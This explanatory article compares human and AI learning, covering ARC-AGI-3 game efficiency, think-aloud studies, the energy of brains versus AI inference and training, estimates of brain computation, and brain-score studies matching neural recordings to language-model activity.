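The reasoning models usually took about as many steps as people did to win a level for the first time. DeepSeek V4-Pro came closest to the human number. Two deep reinforcement learners, DDQN and EfficientZero, needed orders of magnitude more steps.

The reasoning models did worse at shortening their route once they had won. Several repeated their first winning moves, including the detours, even when a shorter route had already appeared in their reasoning. Larger Qwen models did this less than smaller ones, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it at all, so it doesn't look like a fixed limitation of language models.

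The solve rates are harder to compare. People had one minute on each level and then moved on whether or not they had won. A model had to win a level twice before it could continue, so one difficult level could keep it from reaching any later ones. But the models received general hints about how grid games work. All eight models had published weights, and none was as strong as Astra.

The brain scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons. Botos and colleagues showed each model recordings of the human players' games, one screen at a time, and tried to predict the players' brain signals from the model's internal activity. In visual areas, the best models' predictions correlated with the real signals at about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best reinforcement learner stayed below 0.015.

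A correlation of 0.10 accounts for only 1% of the variation in a signal, but brain scans are noisy, and studies of people listening to stories have found similar values. Training improved the models' predictions, since copies with random weights did less than a sixth as well.

However, we can conclude little from this about whether models and people learn alike. The models were only shown the game being played, and removing 90% of the earlier play from a model's input hardly changed the predictions of brain activity. Models and brains seem to be similar in how they represent what is on the screen at that moment. The model that best predicted brain activity, one of the smaller Qwen models, also did not play the most like a person.

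### How people and models describe what they find

Players' own accounts give more direct evidence about how they learn. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, 2026) asked people to think aloud while playing the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. They compared what 64 participants said during 144 successful games with the written reasoning from 119 successful games by models in program-writing and memory harnesses.

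Both people and models used what they already knew. People compared a game with something familiar in 26% of their games, and models in 22%. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea. One model noticed that a game resembled peg solitaire.

People relied on a rough idea of a rule more often than models did. Half of their games included a description that left out details such as exact timing or distance, compared with 14% of the models' games. In one game, a participant noticed that an enemy followed the player's path and planned to lead it on a detour, without working out how far behind the enemy was. A model playing the same game listed the five rows a patrolling enemy visited and calculated that it returned every eight moves.

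The two groups also explored differently. Of the actions people took to get information, 41% were attempts to see what would happen, with no particular theory in mind. For models the figure was 11%, though another 36% of their actions mixed several kinds of exploration. Both groups used 49% of these actions to test a definite idea. After a rule first took effect, people needed an average of 91 more actions to recognise it, and models needed 24.

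This fits Astra's low action counts, but the study probably exaggerates the difference. Liu and colleagues told participants that a detailed commentary mattered more than speed. People also don't say every thought aloud, while a model writes its conclusions explicitly in its notes and code. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling, though the team checked samples by hand and found few errors. Because the study includes only successful games, it can't show why so many people and models fail.

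### What happened before the first move

ARC-AGI-3 starts measuring at the first move, so its results reflect how fast people and models learn a new game given everything they learned before it. An adult tester has spent decades handling objects and perhaps years playing video games, while a model has been pretrained and may also have practised on games. Battleday and colleagues suspect that developers now train models on so many interactive environments that a short new game often resembles a mix of earlier ones.

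The earlier ARC puzzles give some reason to suspect that models have been trained on similar tasks. These puzzles represent colours as numbers, and when the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number. The instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code, so the model's training data almost certainly included ARC puzzles. To prevent such exposure, the foundation deliberately made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones. This stops a model from memorising particular games, but it could still be trained on many games of the same general kind.

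The score does not adjust for earlier practice on similar games. Two otherwise similar models that each finish a level in 40 actions get the same score, even if one practised on a dozen such games and the other on a million. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, the first would rank well above the second.

In the old Atari comparison, the network's hundreds of hours covered everything it had ever learned, including how to tell an object from the background, while the person's few minutes left out childhood. The newer figure of a few dozen moves leaves out the model's training, so the drop from hundreds of hours overstates how much artificial learning has improved.

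The results in *Reason to Play* suggest that much of a learner's speed on a new game comes from what it knows at the start. DDQN, which had to learn everything from play, was far slower than the reasoning models. EMPA was not trained on text, but it starts with a list of possible rules, and it solved nearly as many levels as the best reasoning model.

A score that starts counting at the first move leaves out the model's earlier training, so it cannot show that the model learns more efficiently than a person. This may not matter to a company that wants to know whether a model can cope with unfamiliar software, because the training is already over and the company pays only for the learning that remains.

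## Energy and computation, measured and estimated

ARC-AGI-3 counts an agent's moves but not the energy it uses to choose them. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. A single NVIDIA H100, a processor widely used for AI, draws hundreds of watts, and companies train their largest models on hundreds of thousands of such chips. A watt is one joule per second, so these figures don't measure how much work gets done in that second. An AI system that draws far more power than a brain can still use less energy to complete a whole task.

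### Where the brain's 20 watts come from and go

The brain gets nearly all its energy by burning glucose with oxygen, so its oxygen use gives its power. Seymour Kety and Carl Schmidt worked out how to measure this in living people in the 1940s. Volunteers breathed a little nitrous oxide, and the speed at which the gas built up in blood leaving the brain gave the blood flow. Multiplying the flow by the drop in oxygen between incoming and outgoing blood gives the oxygen used. A typical value is 3.5 millilitres a minute for every 100 grams of brain, and each millilitre releases about 20 joules. For a brain of 1,400 grams:

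3.5 × 14 = 49 millilitres of oxygen per minute

49 × 20 = 980 joules per minute, or about 16 watts

The human brain's power use is usually rounded to 20 watts, and it is somewhat higher in heavier or more active brains. The whole body uses about 100 watts, so the brain, at about a fiftieth of the body's weight, uses roughly a fifth of its energy.

Much of this energy drives pumps that move sodium and potassium ions across the membranes of neurons. Ions flow through the membrane whenever a neuron receives a signal or fires, and the pumps push them back. By most estimates, more than half of the brain's energy goes to signalling and the rest to upkeep, such as replacing proteins and holding each cell's resting voltage. Hard thinking raises the brain's 20 watts by only a few per cent.

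Neurons fire rarely because spikes use a lot of energy. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, cites an average of 0.7 spikes per second. A typical neuron receives far more signals than it sends, about 4,200 a second through its synapses. This sparse, event-driven activity is the main contrast with AI chips, which run on a clock and normally carry out every multiplication in a layer, including many by zero. Engineers have narrowed the difference a little with some chips that can skip zeros and with mixture-of-experts models, which skip most of their weights for each token.

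### Why chips spend so much on moving data

A synapse stores its strength where it acts on a signal. In an ordinary computer, memory and processor are separate, so a network's weights have to move between them. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of main memory, but its largest cache, the fast memory near the calculating units, holds only 50 megabytes. A model with 10 billion one-byte weights takes up 10 gigabytes, so the chip must fetch nearly all of them from main memory again for each new token. At 3.3 terabytes per second, this takes about 3 milliseconds, and most of the calculating units are idle during that time. At the chip's rated maximum of 700 watts, it uses about 2 joules per token.

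Operators reduce the cost by batching, which means answering many users at once so that each weight serves all of them when it arrives. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as:

E(b) = (m × b + k) / b = m + k / b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy for loading the weights, and m is the extra energy for each request. If k is 2 joules and m is 0.05 joules, each token takes 2.05 joules with one user and 0.10 joules with 40. Large batches also make everyone wait longer for the next word. A brain cannot answer 40 people at once, but it responds quickly and efficiently without batching.

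Energy use per operation now accounts for less of the difference between brains and computers. If 10¹⁴ synapses each carry 0.7 signals a second on 20 watts, the brain handles 3.5 trillion synaptic events per joule, and with 10¹⁵ synapses it handles 35 trillion. Most of the 170 AI chips that Olin-Ammentorp compared perform fewer operations per joule than the lower figure, but some that calculate with low-precision numbers approach or exceed it. The gap in memory is much wider. At an estimated 4.7 bits per synapse, the brain stores 59 to 590 terabytes, at least 200 times as much as the largest of these systems.

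Neuromorphic hardware copies the brain's arrangement by putting memory close to the processor and calculating only when a signal arrives. In an event camera, for example, each pixel responds only when the light reaching it changes, so a still scene uses very little power. Riaz, in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*, reports that the Australian company BrainChip already sells a neuromorphic processor for low-power cameras and sensors. Riaz expects a range of specialised chips to work alongside conventional ones, which remain better suited to the dense arithmetic of large networks.

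### The energy of one answer

The best measurement from a company's own servers comes from Google. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. They counted the AI chips, the computers that host them, machines kept idle for busy periods, and cooling. They left out training, the wider internet and the user's own device. In terms of a 20-watt brain:

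0.24 watt-hours × 3,600 = 864 joules

864 joules ÷ 20 watts = 43 seconds

If a person needs more than 43 seconds to produce an equally good reply, their brain uses more energy than the model. This comparison goes out of date quickly. Google reports that the median prompt used 33 times as much energy a year earlier, enough to run a brain for about 24 minutes.

Other estimates for ordinary chat are similar. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, calculated a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large models under realistic conditions. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates for many kinds of task, in which five independent estimates for ordinary chat ranged from 0.24 to 0.42 watt-hours.

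Longer tasks use far more energy. The table shows how long a person could work on the same amount, counting first only the brain and then the whole body.

| Task | Energy (watt-hours) | 20-watt brain | 100-watt body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, 2025 | 0.24 | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Typical answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 (1.1 to 34) | 14 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Long prompt to GPT-5 with high reasoning | 33.8 | 1 hour 41 minutes | 20 minutes |
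| Agent run on a local machine | 17 to 98 | 52 minutes to 5 hours | 10 to 59 minutes |
| Task for a cloud-based coding agent | 150 (60 to 290) | 7.5 hours | 1.5 hours |

Only the Gemini and local-machine figures come from measured energy. The value for reasoning models is Bahi's median, and nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modelling study. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) takes the GPT-5 figure from an earlier study, which estimated it. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) recorded the energy that locally run agents used on engineering tasks and found that it depended almost entirely on how long they ran.

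The figure for the coding agent rests on one person's work. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own logs. His 1,138 prompts triggered more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of these were earlier material that the agent reread at each step, and 0.4% were new output. The logs count tokens exactly, but nobody outside the companies knows how much energy each token takes, and the energy used for rereading is the most uncertain. Hausfather is also a heavy user. He estimated about 600 watt-hours for his median session, while another analyst, Simon Couch, estimated 41 for his own.

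Failed runs increase the energy used per success. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) describes a small Mistral model that finished every task but succeeded on only 76% of them, so each success took about 1.3 times the energy of an average run (1 ÷ 0.76). In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, a failed run used between 0.94 and 2.9 times as much energy as a successful one, depending on the test condition. If a coding agent succeeds half the time and its failures use as much energy as its successes, each success takes 300 watt-hours, the energy a human brain uses in 15 hours, instead of 150. The estimate for humans needs the same correction, since people also make false starts.

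### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp compares people and models word by word. People converse at about 200 words a minute, so on 20 watts a brain uses:

20 × 60 ÷ 200 = 6 joules per word

Twelve language models running on NVIDIA chips used less than this, even though he assumes a generous two tokens per word. The brain is also seeing, hearing and keeping the body alive during a conversation, but he counts all 20 watts because a person cannot switch these functions off to save energy.

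This is good evidence that a well-used data centre can produce fluent text on less energy than a speaking person. But as Olin-Ammentorp stresses, the advantage depends on batching. A model serving one user would lose much of it. The measurements cover only the processors, and Bahi multiplies such figures by 1.72 to allow for the rest of the server and cooling.

A more serious difficulty with comparing energy per word is that a word of small talk counts the same as a word of a legal opinion. The long GPT-5 prompt in the table has 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output. At three quarters of a word per token, the answer is about 1,125 words long, and producing it takes 108 joules per word, 18 times the figure for human speech. But a person doing the same job would first have to read 7,500 words, which takes half an hour at 250 words a minute. If writing the answer took another hour, the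 brain would use 30 watt-hours in total, close to the model's 33.8, and the whole body would use 150.

### Training a model and raising a person

Twenty years of a 20-watt brain take:

20 watts × 24 hours × 365 days × 20 years ≈ 3.5 megawatt-hours

David Patterson and colleagues estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, which is the best-known early figure for a large language model. That is about 370 times the energy a human brain uses in 20 years at 20 watts.

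Training runs have grown enormously since then. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts recent frontier training at about 10²⁶ calculations. The guide compares the energy for the final version of xAI's Grok 4 with a year's supply for a town of 4,000 Americans, which is too loose for a precise sum. A rough estimate can start from the calculations instead. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ a second. Suppose training achieves 40% of this, and the data centre draws 1,400 watts for each 700-watt chip, since Ostrovsky reports that less than half the power goes to the chips themselves. Then:

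4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second ÷ 1,400 watts ≈ 2.9 × 10¹¹ calculations per joule

10²⁶ ÷ (2.9 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁴ joules ≈ 100,000 megawatt-hours

The true figure for any particular model could easily be several times higher or lower, but its ratio to the figure for a human upbringing depends much more on what one counts.

| What is counted | Model (megawatt-hours) | Person (megawatt-hours) | Result |
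|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run against the brain | 100,000 | 3.5 | Model uses 29,000 times as much |
| Final training run against the whole body | 100,000 | 17.5 | Model uses 5,700 times as much |
| All development against the whole body | at least 400,000 | 17.5 | Model uses at least 23,000 times as much |
| Final training run, shared among a billion users, against the brain | 0.0001 | 3.5 | Person uses 35,000 times as much |

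The third row includes failed runs, experiments and models that were never released to the public. Ostrovsky reports that the final run accounts for less than a quarter of research computing at each of three companies. If energy use rises in proportion to computing, the total is at least four times that of the final run. The last row uses a round figure of one billion because ChatGPT had roughly that many weekly users in June 2026.

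Sharing the cost also changes the energy per answer. If each of N answers takes a share of the training, then:

energy per answer = energy to run the model + training energy ÷ N

A model that answers a billion messages a day for a year gives 365 billion answers, so 100,000 megawatt-hours of training adds 0.27 watt-hours to each. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) cites earlier work that measured this effect, with each use of a model becoming more efficient as its total use grows. Ostrovsky estimates that a reply from a free chatbot takes 0.6 watt-hours, including its share of the energy used in development, which is as much as a brain uses in 108 seconds.

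Whether to divide a network's training energy among its users depends on the question. The total should be left whole when estimating the energy needed to produce one competent system, but divided when estimating the energy used per person to serve a million people, because a company can copy the weights to as many machines as it likes. A surgeon's training also benefits thousands of patients, but a hospital that wants a second surgeon has to train another person.

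### Altman's argument and the replies to it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared training AI to raising a child when an interviewer in New Delhi asked about AI's electricity use on 20 February 2026. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he replied, according to *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He mentioned twenty years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He argued that a fair comparison would look at how much energy a trained model and a trained person each use to answer a question, and that AI had probably already caught up by that measure.

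Altman is right that the stages should match, so the energy of training a model should not be compared with the energy a person uses to answer one question. The figures above also support his conclusion for short written answers, but less clearly for agents. An agent that uses 150 watt-hours on a coding task matches the energy use of a human brain only if a person would need 7.5 hours for the task, or 1.5 hours if the whole body's energy is counted.

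Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticised the remark, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reported. One strong reply is that people eat whether or not they answer questions. If a firm gives a bookkeeper's work to a model, the bookkeeper still eats, so the data centre's electricity adds to the world's energy use and replaces very little of it. Parents also do not raise children to get answers from them, so it is odd to count the energy used in raising a child as energy used to produce answers.

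If an estimate of the energy it took to produce a living person's intelligence includes the food their evolutionary ancestors ate, an estimate for a language model must include that food too, because the model learned from text written by people with the same ancestors. The model's total must also include the electricity used for training.

The energy of a single answer also does not show whether AI uses too much electricity overall, because tasks that each use little energy by human standards can still put a heavy load on the grid if people request enough of them. Bahi calculates that a billion people who each used twenty short chat answers and ten agent tasks a day would need an average of 63 gigawatts, about as much as all the world's data centres were expected to draw in 2026.

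### Estimates of the brain's computation

Some researchers compare brains and models by the number of operations they perform instead of the energy they use. The best-known survey is Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Many of the estimates he reviewed fall between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough for a computer to do what the brain does, given the right software.

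His "mechanistic" method counts the signals a computer would have to imitate. At the low end, 10¹⁴ synapses each carry 0.1 signals a second and each signal takes one operation, which gives 10¹³ operations a second. At the high end, 10¹⁵ synapses each carry one signal a second and each signal takes 100 operations, which gives 10¹⁷. The result depends heavily on how much detail matters. If imitating one neuron takes a network with several layers, as in the pyramidal-cell experiment described earlier, the number of operations per signal could be much higher.

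The "functional" method starts with a part of the brain whose function engineers can already replicate. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in the 1990s that a computer could match the retina's processing with about 10⁹ operations a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he multiplied by that ratio to get 10¹⁴ operations a second for the whole brain. This assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful processing for its size as the retina does.

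Physics also sets an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Real cells are far less efficient, so the limit is very loose. Carlsmith also considered estimates based on how much the parts of the brain communicate, but found this approach less developed.

If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds). Epoch AI has estimated that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 500 times as many. Across Carlsmith's range for the brain's operations per second, that ratio could be anywhere from 5 to 50,000.

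Even this range depends on how an operation is defined. *Natural Intelligence* (Lloyd and Reilly, 2025) shows how much the count changes under different definitions.

| What counts as an operation in the brain | Per second | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Information carried by spikes | a few times 10¹² | a few times 10²¹ |
| The firing of a neuron or synapse | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ |
| A transmitter molecule released or bound | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁸ |

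A thirty-year-old's brain has performed 20 times as many operations as were used to train Grok 4 by the last definition, but only about a hundred-thousandth as many by the first. Lloyd and Reilly go further by counting chemical changes throughout the body, at 10²⁰ to 10²² a second, and conclude that one person processes more information than all the world's data centres. Most of that activity is ordinary cell chemistry, which also occurs in a person in a deep coma.

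Operations are a doubtful unit for comparing brains and computers because the number of operations need not correspond to the amount of useful work. A chip can multiply two five-digit numbers in a single operation. A person who takes two minutes to do the same multiplication uses about 10¹⁷ operations at Carlsmith's middle estimate, but does no more arithmetic and may get the wrong answer. A computer might also need an enormous number of operations to imitate a chemical process that occurs naturally in a synapse. The joule is at least a consistent unit, since it measures the same quantity in a brain and in a data centre.

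### What energy use says about ability

Energy use is a poor measure of what a system can do. The energy used by Google's median Gemini prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year, which does not imply that Gemini became 33 times more or less capable. A model can also give the same answer to a question at very different energy per token, depending on whether it processes the question alone or in a batch with forty others.

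The brain runs on 20 watts, which proves that human abilities require no more power than that. No law of physics therefore requires an artificial system with the same abilities to use a power station's output. But silicon chips may not be able to match the brain's power use, and today's networks may not match it even on better hardware. Power use is also separate from efficiency in Chollet's sense, since a low-power chip that needed a million practice games would still be a slow learner.

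Energy limits ability when the supply is fixed. Reasoning models often do better when they can produce more tokens before answering, so reducing the energy used per token can improve their answers for the same electricity. A data centre can draw more power for a hard problem, but a battery-powered robot has to divide its charge between computation and movement, as an animal divides the energy from its food. Using 150 watt-hours on one task would drain an ordinary laptop battery two or three times.

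## Whether they arrive at similar internal workings: brain recordings and model activity

A person and a language model may finish a sentence with the same word but take different steps to get there. To compare the steps, neuroscientists give people and a model the same sentences or pictures. They record the people's brain activity with scanners or electrodes. The model's activity is the numbers its units produce, which researchers can read exactly.

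### From recordings to a brain score

No unit in a model is the known counterpart of a particular spot in the brain, so researchers can't compare the two sets of recordings item by item. Instead they use linear regression to predict the response at each spot as a weighted sum of the activity of many units:

predicted response = b₁u₁ + b₂u₂ + … + bₙuₙ

Here u₁ to uₙ are the units' activities for one sentence. The researchers choose the values of b that best fit the brain's responses to some of the sentences, without changing the model's own weights. They then predict the responses to the remaining sentences and calculate r, the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

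Even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1, because the recorded response to the same sentence varies from one occasion to the next. Researchers therefore estimate the highest correlation that this noise allows, the noise ceiling c, and report:

brain score = r / c

*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) scored 43 language models on three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, scored best overall. The last column of the table gives r², the share of the variation in the raw signal that the model accounts for.

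| Recordings | Noise ceiling | GPT-2 XL's score | Share of raw variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reading passages in an fMRI scanner | 0.32 | close to 100% | about 10% |
| People reading sentences, with electrodes on the brain's surface | 0.17 | close to 100% | about 3% |
| People hearing five-minute stories in an fMRI scanner | 0.20 | 32% | about 0.4% |

A score of 100% means a weighted sum of the model's units predicts these recordings about as well as their noise allows. It doesn't mean the model does everything the brain does with a sentence, since a noisy recording may miss most of what the brain is doing. Recordings of single cells in monkey visual cortex are much more reliable, with a ceiling of about 0.82, so a high score there is harder to get.

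### Evidence that brains and language models converge

Schrimpf and colleagues found that models that better predicted the next word also had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. These models also better predicted how long people spent reading each word. Skill at other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, had no such relation to brain scores. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is itself optimised for prediction.

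However, a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about a fifth of the differences among the models. The middle layers of the networks also matched the brain better than the final layer, which is closest to choosing the next word. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery* offers another explanation. A network that learns to predict words discovers features of language that are useful for many purposes, and a brain might use the same features even if prediction were not its main goal. The middle layers' closer match to the brain fits this explanation rather well.

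In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) compared people's next-word predictions with GPT-2's. Fifty people went through the transcript of a half-hour podcast and guessed each of its 5,113 words before seeing it. On average they were right 28% of the time, whereas always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. The words people found easy to guess were mostly the ones GPT-2 predicted well, with a correlation of 0.79.

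Nine patients with epilepsy, who had electrodes on the surface of the brain, then listened to the same podcast without being asked to predict anything. Goldstein and colleagues represented each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and used these numbers to predict the electrical signals. The predictions were best 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, but were better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before it. This suggested that the brain had started to represent the word before the patient heard it.

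In a later study, published in *Nature Communications* in November 2025, Goldstein's team compared the order of processing in the brain and in a language model. HealthDay's *Study Finds Human Language Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words* (2026) reports that early brain responses best matched the model's early layers, while later responses matched deeper layers, which use more context. Sigmalive's Greek-language report *Νέα μελέτη* gives a correlation of 0.85 between a layer's depth and the time of its best match in Broca's area, a region important for speech. This correlation describes how regular the order is and does not imply that the model accounts for most of the brain's activity.

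Context may also influence brains and models in similar ways. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "attention weights" to set how much each earlier word affects how it processes the current one. In *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026) found that the hippocampus's response to a word reflects the words before it, and that the influence of those words correlates with a model's attention weights.

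### Signals before a word begins

The activity before a word begins is weaker evidence of prediction than it first seemed, because neighbouring words are related. When a listener hears "United Kingdom", the brain responds to "United". Because "Kingdom" often follows "United", a regression can use the numbers for "Kingdom" to predict that response, even if the listener was not predicting the next word.

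Researchers have tested this by replacing the brain recordings with data that cannot predict anything, such as the sound of the story. The numbers representing an upcoming word could still be used to estimate the sound before that word began, and the estimates were better when the word was easy to guess. Goldstein and colleagues had tried to rule out this problem by removing the previous word's information from the next word's numbers, but the effect appeared in the sound even after a similar correction, so this kind of correction is not enough. Another analysis found no stable overlap between brain activity before and after a word begins, although we would expect some overlap if the brain activated the word in advance.

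Brain responses after a word is heard provide better evidence. Neuroscience News' *Human Brains and AI Share Predictive Language Processing Principles* describes recordings from people listening to an audiobook, whose brains responded more to unexpected words than to predictable ones. In other recordings, the response varied with the logarithm of the word's probability, which is also the basis of the error used in pretraining. Brains are clearly sensitive to how predictable a word is, but it is less clear whether they select a particular word before hearing it.

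### What simple features and untrained networks can match

A model can also get a high brain score for reasons that have little to do with language. Suppose a patch of cortex responds with a strength of 4, 8 and 12 to sentences of 4, 8 and 12 words. If one unit in a model becomes more active with every word, whatever the word is, regression will predict the patch's response perfectly.

In 2025 Nima Hadidi and colleagues found that, in recordings of people reading passages, the length of each sentence and its position in the passage could account for the apparent success of untrained language models. Once they added the meanings of individual words, without context, these features also explained much of the brain activity that a trained model had predicted. They also criticised choosing test sentences at random. Brain signals drift slowly, so a regression can do well on a sentence simply because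 it was fitted to the sentences just before and after it.

Schrimpf and colleagues had themselves noticed that untrained networks scored well. GPT-2 XL with random weights averaged about 51%, only about 20% below its score after training. Training raised scores by 53% on average across all the models, but on two of the three sets of recordings it sometimes lowered them. An equally long list of random numbers for each word, generated without the network's architecture, scored below 15% on average, so the large number of units alone does not explain the untrained networks' scores.

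Vision researchers have found something similar. In 2025 Michael Bonner's group at Johns Hopkins University reported that untrained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture, can, with enough filters, match visual cortex activity in monkeys and people well. Enlarging other kinds of network helped much less.

These results may mean that a network's layout captures part of what evolution built into the brain. Schrimpf and colleagues suggest this for language, and it is plausible for vision, where neurons in the early visual areas also respond to small patches of a scene. But a language model with random weights can't finish a sentence or answer a question. If it still gets half the possible score for resembling the brain, much of that score must measure something other than the ability to use language. The more informative figure is how much a trained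 model adds to the predictions of an untrained one and of simple features such as sentence length.

### Phrase boundaries and word order

Pretraining counts an error on the first word of a sentence the same as an error on any other word, but a 2026 study in *Nature Neuroscience* found that the human brain treats the first word differently. According to ESI (2026), the Frankfurt neuroscience institute that took part, the researchers expected people to group words into constituents (units such as phrases and clauses) and to predict words better within a constituent than across its boundary. Experiments on brain activity and behaviour confirmed this.

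In the sentence "the man with the old dog walked home", "dog" ends one phrase and "walked" begins the next. According to the study, the brain puts less effort into predicting "walked" than into predicting "dog". In IBM's *Why the human brain may hold the key to cheaper, smarter AI*, Nai Ding of Zhejiang University, one of the researchers, attributes this to working memory, which holds only a few items. At the end of a phrase, the brain therefore compresses the words into a single meaning, and this leaves less effort for predicting the next word.

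Randy Harris, a professor of rhetoric at the University of Waterloo, prefers a simpler explanation, telling IBM that people are more open about what might come next once a phrase is over. The first word of a phrase is often harder for a language model to guess too, so lower accuracy at a boundary would not by itself show that the brain was saving effort. To show that, researchers would have to compare the accuracy with how well people could have predicted the word from what came before.

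Reading times give Ding's account some independent support. *Processing at Phrase Boundaries During Self-Paced Reading* (Hooper, Dengler and colleagues, 2026) found that people reading sentences one word at a time slowed down most at phrase boundaries, as we would expect if finishing a phrase takes work. A more direct test would compare long and short phrases followed by equally predictable words. If compression uses up effort needed for prediction, prediction should suffer more after the long phrases.

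A transformer can refer back to every word in its context, while a person, if Ding is right, keeps the gist of a finished phrase and loses much of the wording. Models may still be sensitive to phrases. *Beyond next-word prediction*, a preprint, examines how phrase building affects the match between models and brains. It sets out two rival views of that match, one that brains and models are sensitive to the same statistical patterns, and the other that they share at least some representations of linguistic structure.

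Sentences with the same words in a different order can help to separate these views. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same vocabulary and length but opposite meanings. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reports an fMRI study in *eLife* that suggests language models organise the meanings of such sentences quite differently from people. Ordinary stories contain few pairs like this, so a model can score well on a story without representing who did what to whom in the way a brain does.

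### How different computations can produce similar activity

One system can accurately predict another without sharing its mechanism. On a sunny day, a sundial's shadow predicts the position of a mechanical clock's hour hand almost perfectly because both follow the time of day, but the sun moves the shadow, while a spring and gears move the hand. Similarly, a brain and a model that process the same story both follow its topics, grammar and rhythm, so their activity will be related even if they process the story differently.

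Activity can also look different when two systems do the same job. Suppose two machines add numbers from 0 to 7, but one represents each number by a single voltage and the other by three binary digits. Linear regression can predict the voltage perfectly from the digits by multiplying them by 4, 2 and 1 and adding the results. But when the voltage is used to predict the last digit, which depends on whether the number is odd or even, the correlation is only about 0.22. The score therefore depends on which machine is used to predict the other, even though both hold the same information.

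The scale of the recordings also matters, because one fMRI measurement combines the effects of hundreds of thousands of neurons. NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026) describes a study that recorded individual neurons in eight patients during conversation. The Chinese report by 季 (2026), *大脑如何构建句子*, adds that about 9% of the 579 neurons responded to a word's part of speech. Most of the language-related neurons dealt with either sentence structure or meaning, and very few with both. Individual neurons also carried different information from the combined electrical signal around them. A model could therefore match the combined signal closely but divide the processing quite differently from the neurons that produce that signal.

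### Causal tests

Disabling part of a brain or model can test whether an ability depends on that part. Brain scans can show only that a network of frontal and temporal areas, usually on the left side, is active during language, but strokes and injuries have shown that people need these areas for it. Some people with severe damage there can hardly understand a sentence but can still do arithmetic.

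Researchers can switch off chosen units in a model, a procedure called ablation. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used a standard brain-scanning test to find the units in language models that respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words. Switching off these units badly damaged the models' language, while switching off the same number of random units did not. This parallels brain injury, but it shows only that both systems have specialised parts, which might still work differently.

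*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tests whether reducing a language model's match with brain recordings impairs its performance. The researchers altered models so that they no longer matched the recordings well but could still model text, and compared them with versions that kept the match. The altered models did worse on linguistic tasks. So the features that predict brain activity are also useful to the model, which a correlation alone could not establish. But grammar and word meaning would be useful to any system that handles language, so removing them would harm the model whether or not it uses them as a brain does.

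A stronger test would be to damage corresponding parts of both systems and compare their mistakes. If a model's middle layers do the same job as an area of cortex, damage to either should cause similar confusions, for example between who bit and who was bitten, and leave similar abilities intact. A series of such matches would be much harder to explain than a high brain score if the two systems used different mechanisms.

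### From similar behaviour to similar process

Early work on vision suggested that similar behaviour and similar processing go together. Across hundreds of networks, those that were better at recognising objects also matched the visual cortex better. But Drew Linsley, Thomas Serre and colleagues reported in 2023 that as networks became still more accurate at classifying photographs, they became worse at predicting the activity of neurons in the monkey brain's object-recognition area.

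The same could happen with language. Much of the best-known evidence for convergence comes from GPT-2, which is far weaker than current models. Newer models are trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, and many are reasoning models, so results from GPT-2 may not apply to them. The game-playing study described earlier did compare brain scans with recent reasoning models, but the correlations were low before any correction for noise.

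Shared mistakes are better evidence of similar processing than shared successes, because there are many ways to be wrong. In the podcast experiment, people's most common guess and GPT-2's best guess were both wrong for 54.7% of the words. The two guesses matched for 49.1% of all words and were both right for 27.6%, so they were the same wrong word for 21.5%. That is about two fifths of the cases in which both were wrong, far more than chance would produce with a vocabulary of thousands of words. People and GPT-2 must have learned very similar things about which words are likely in English.

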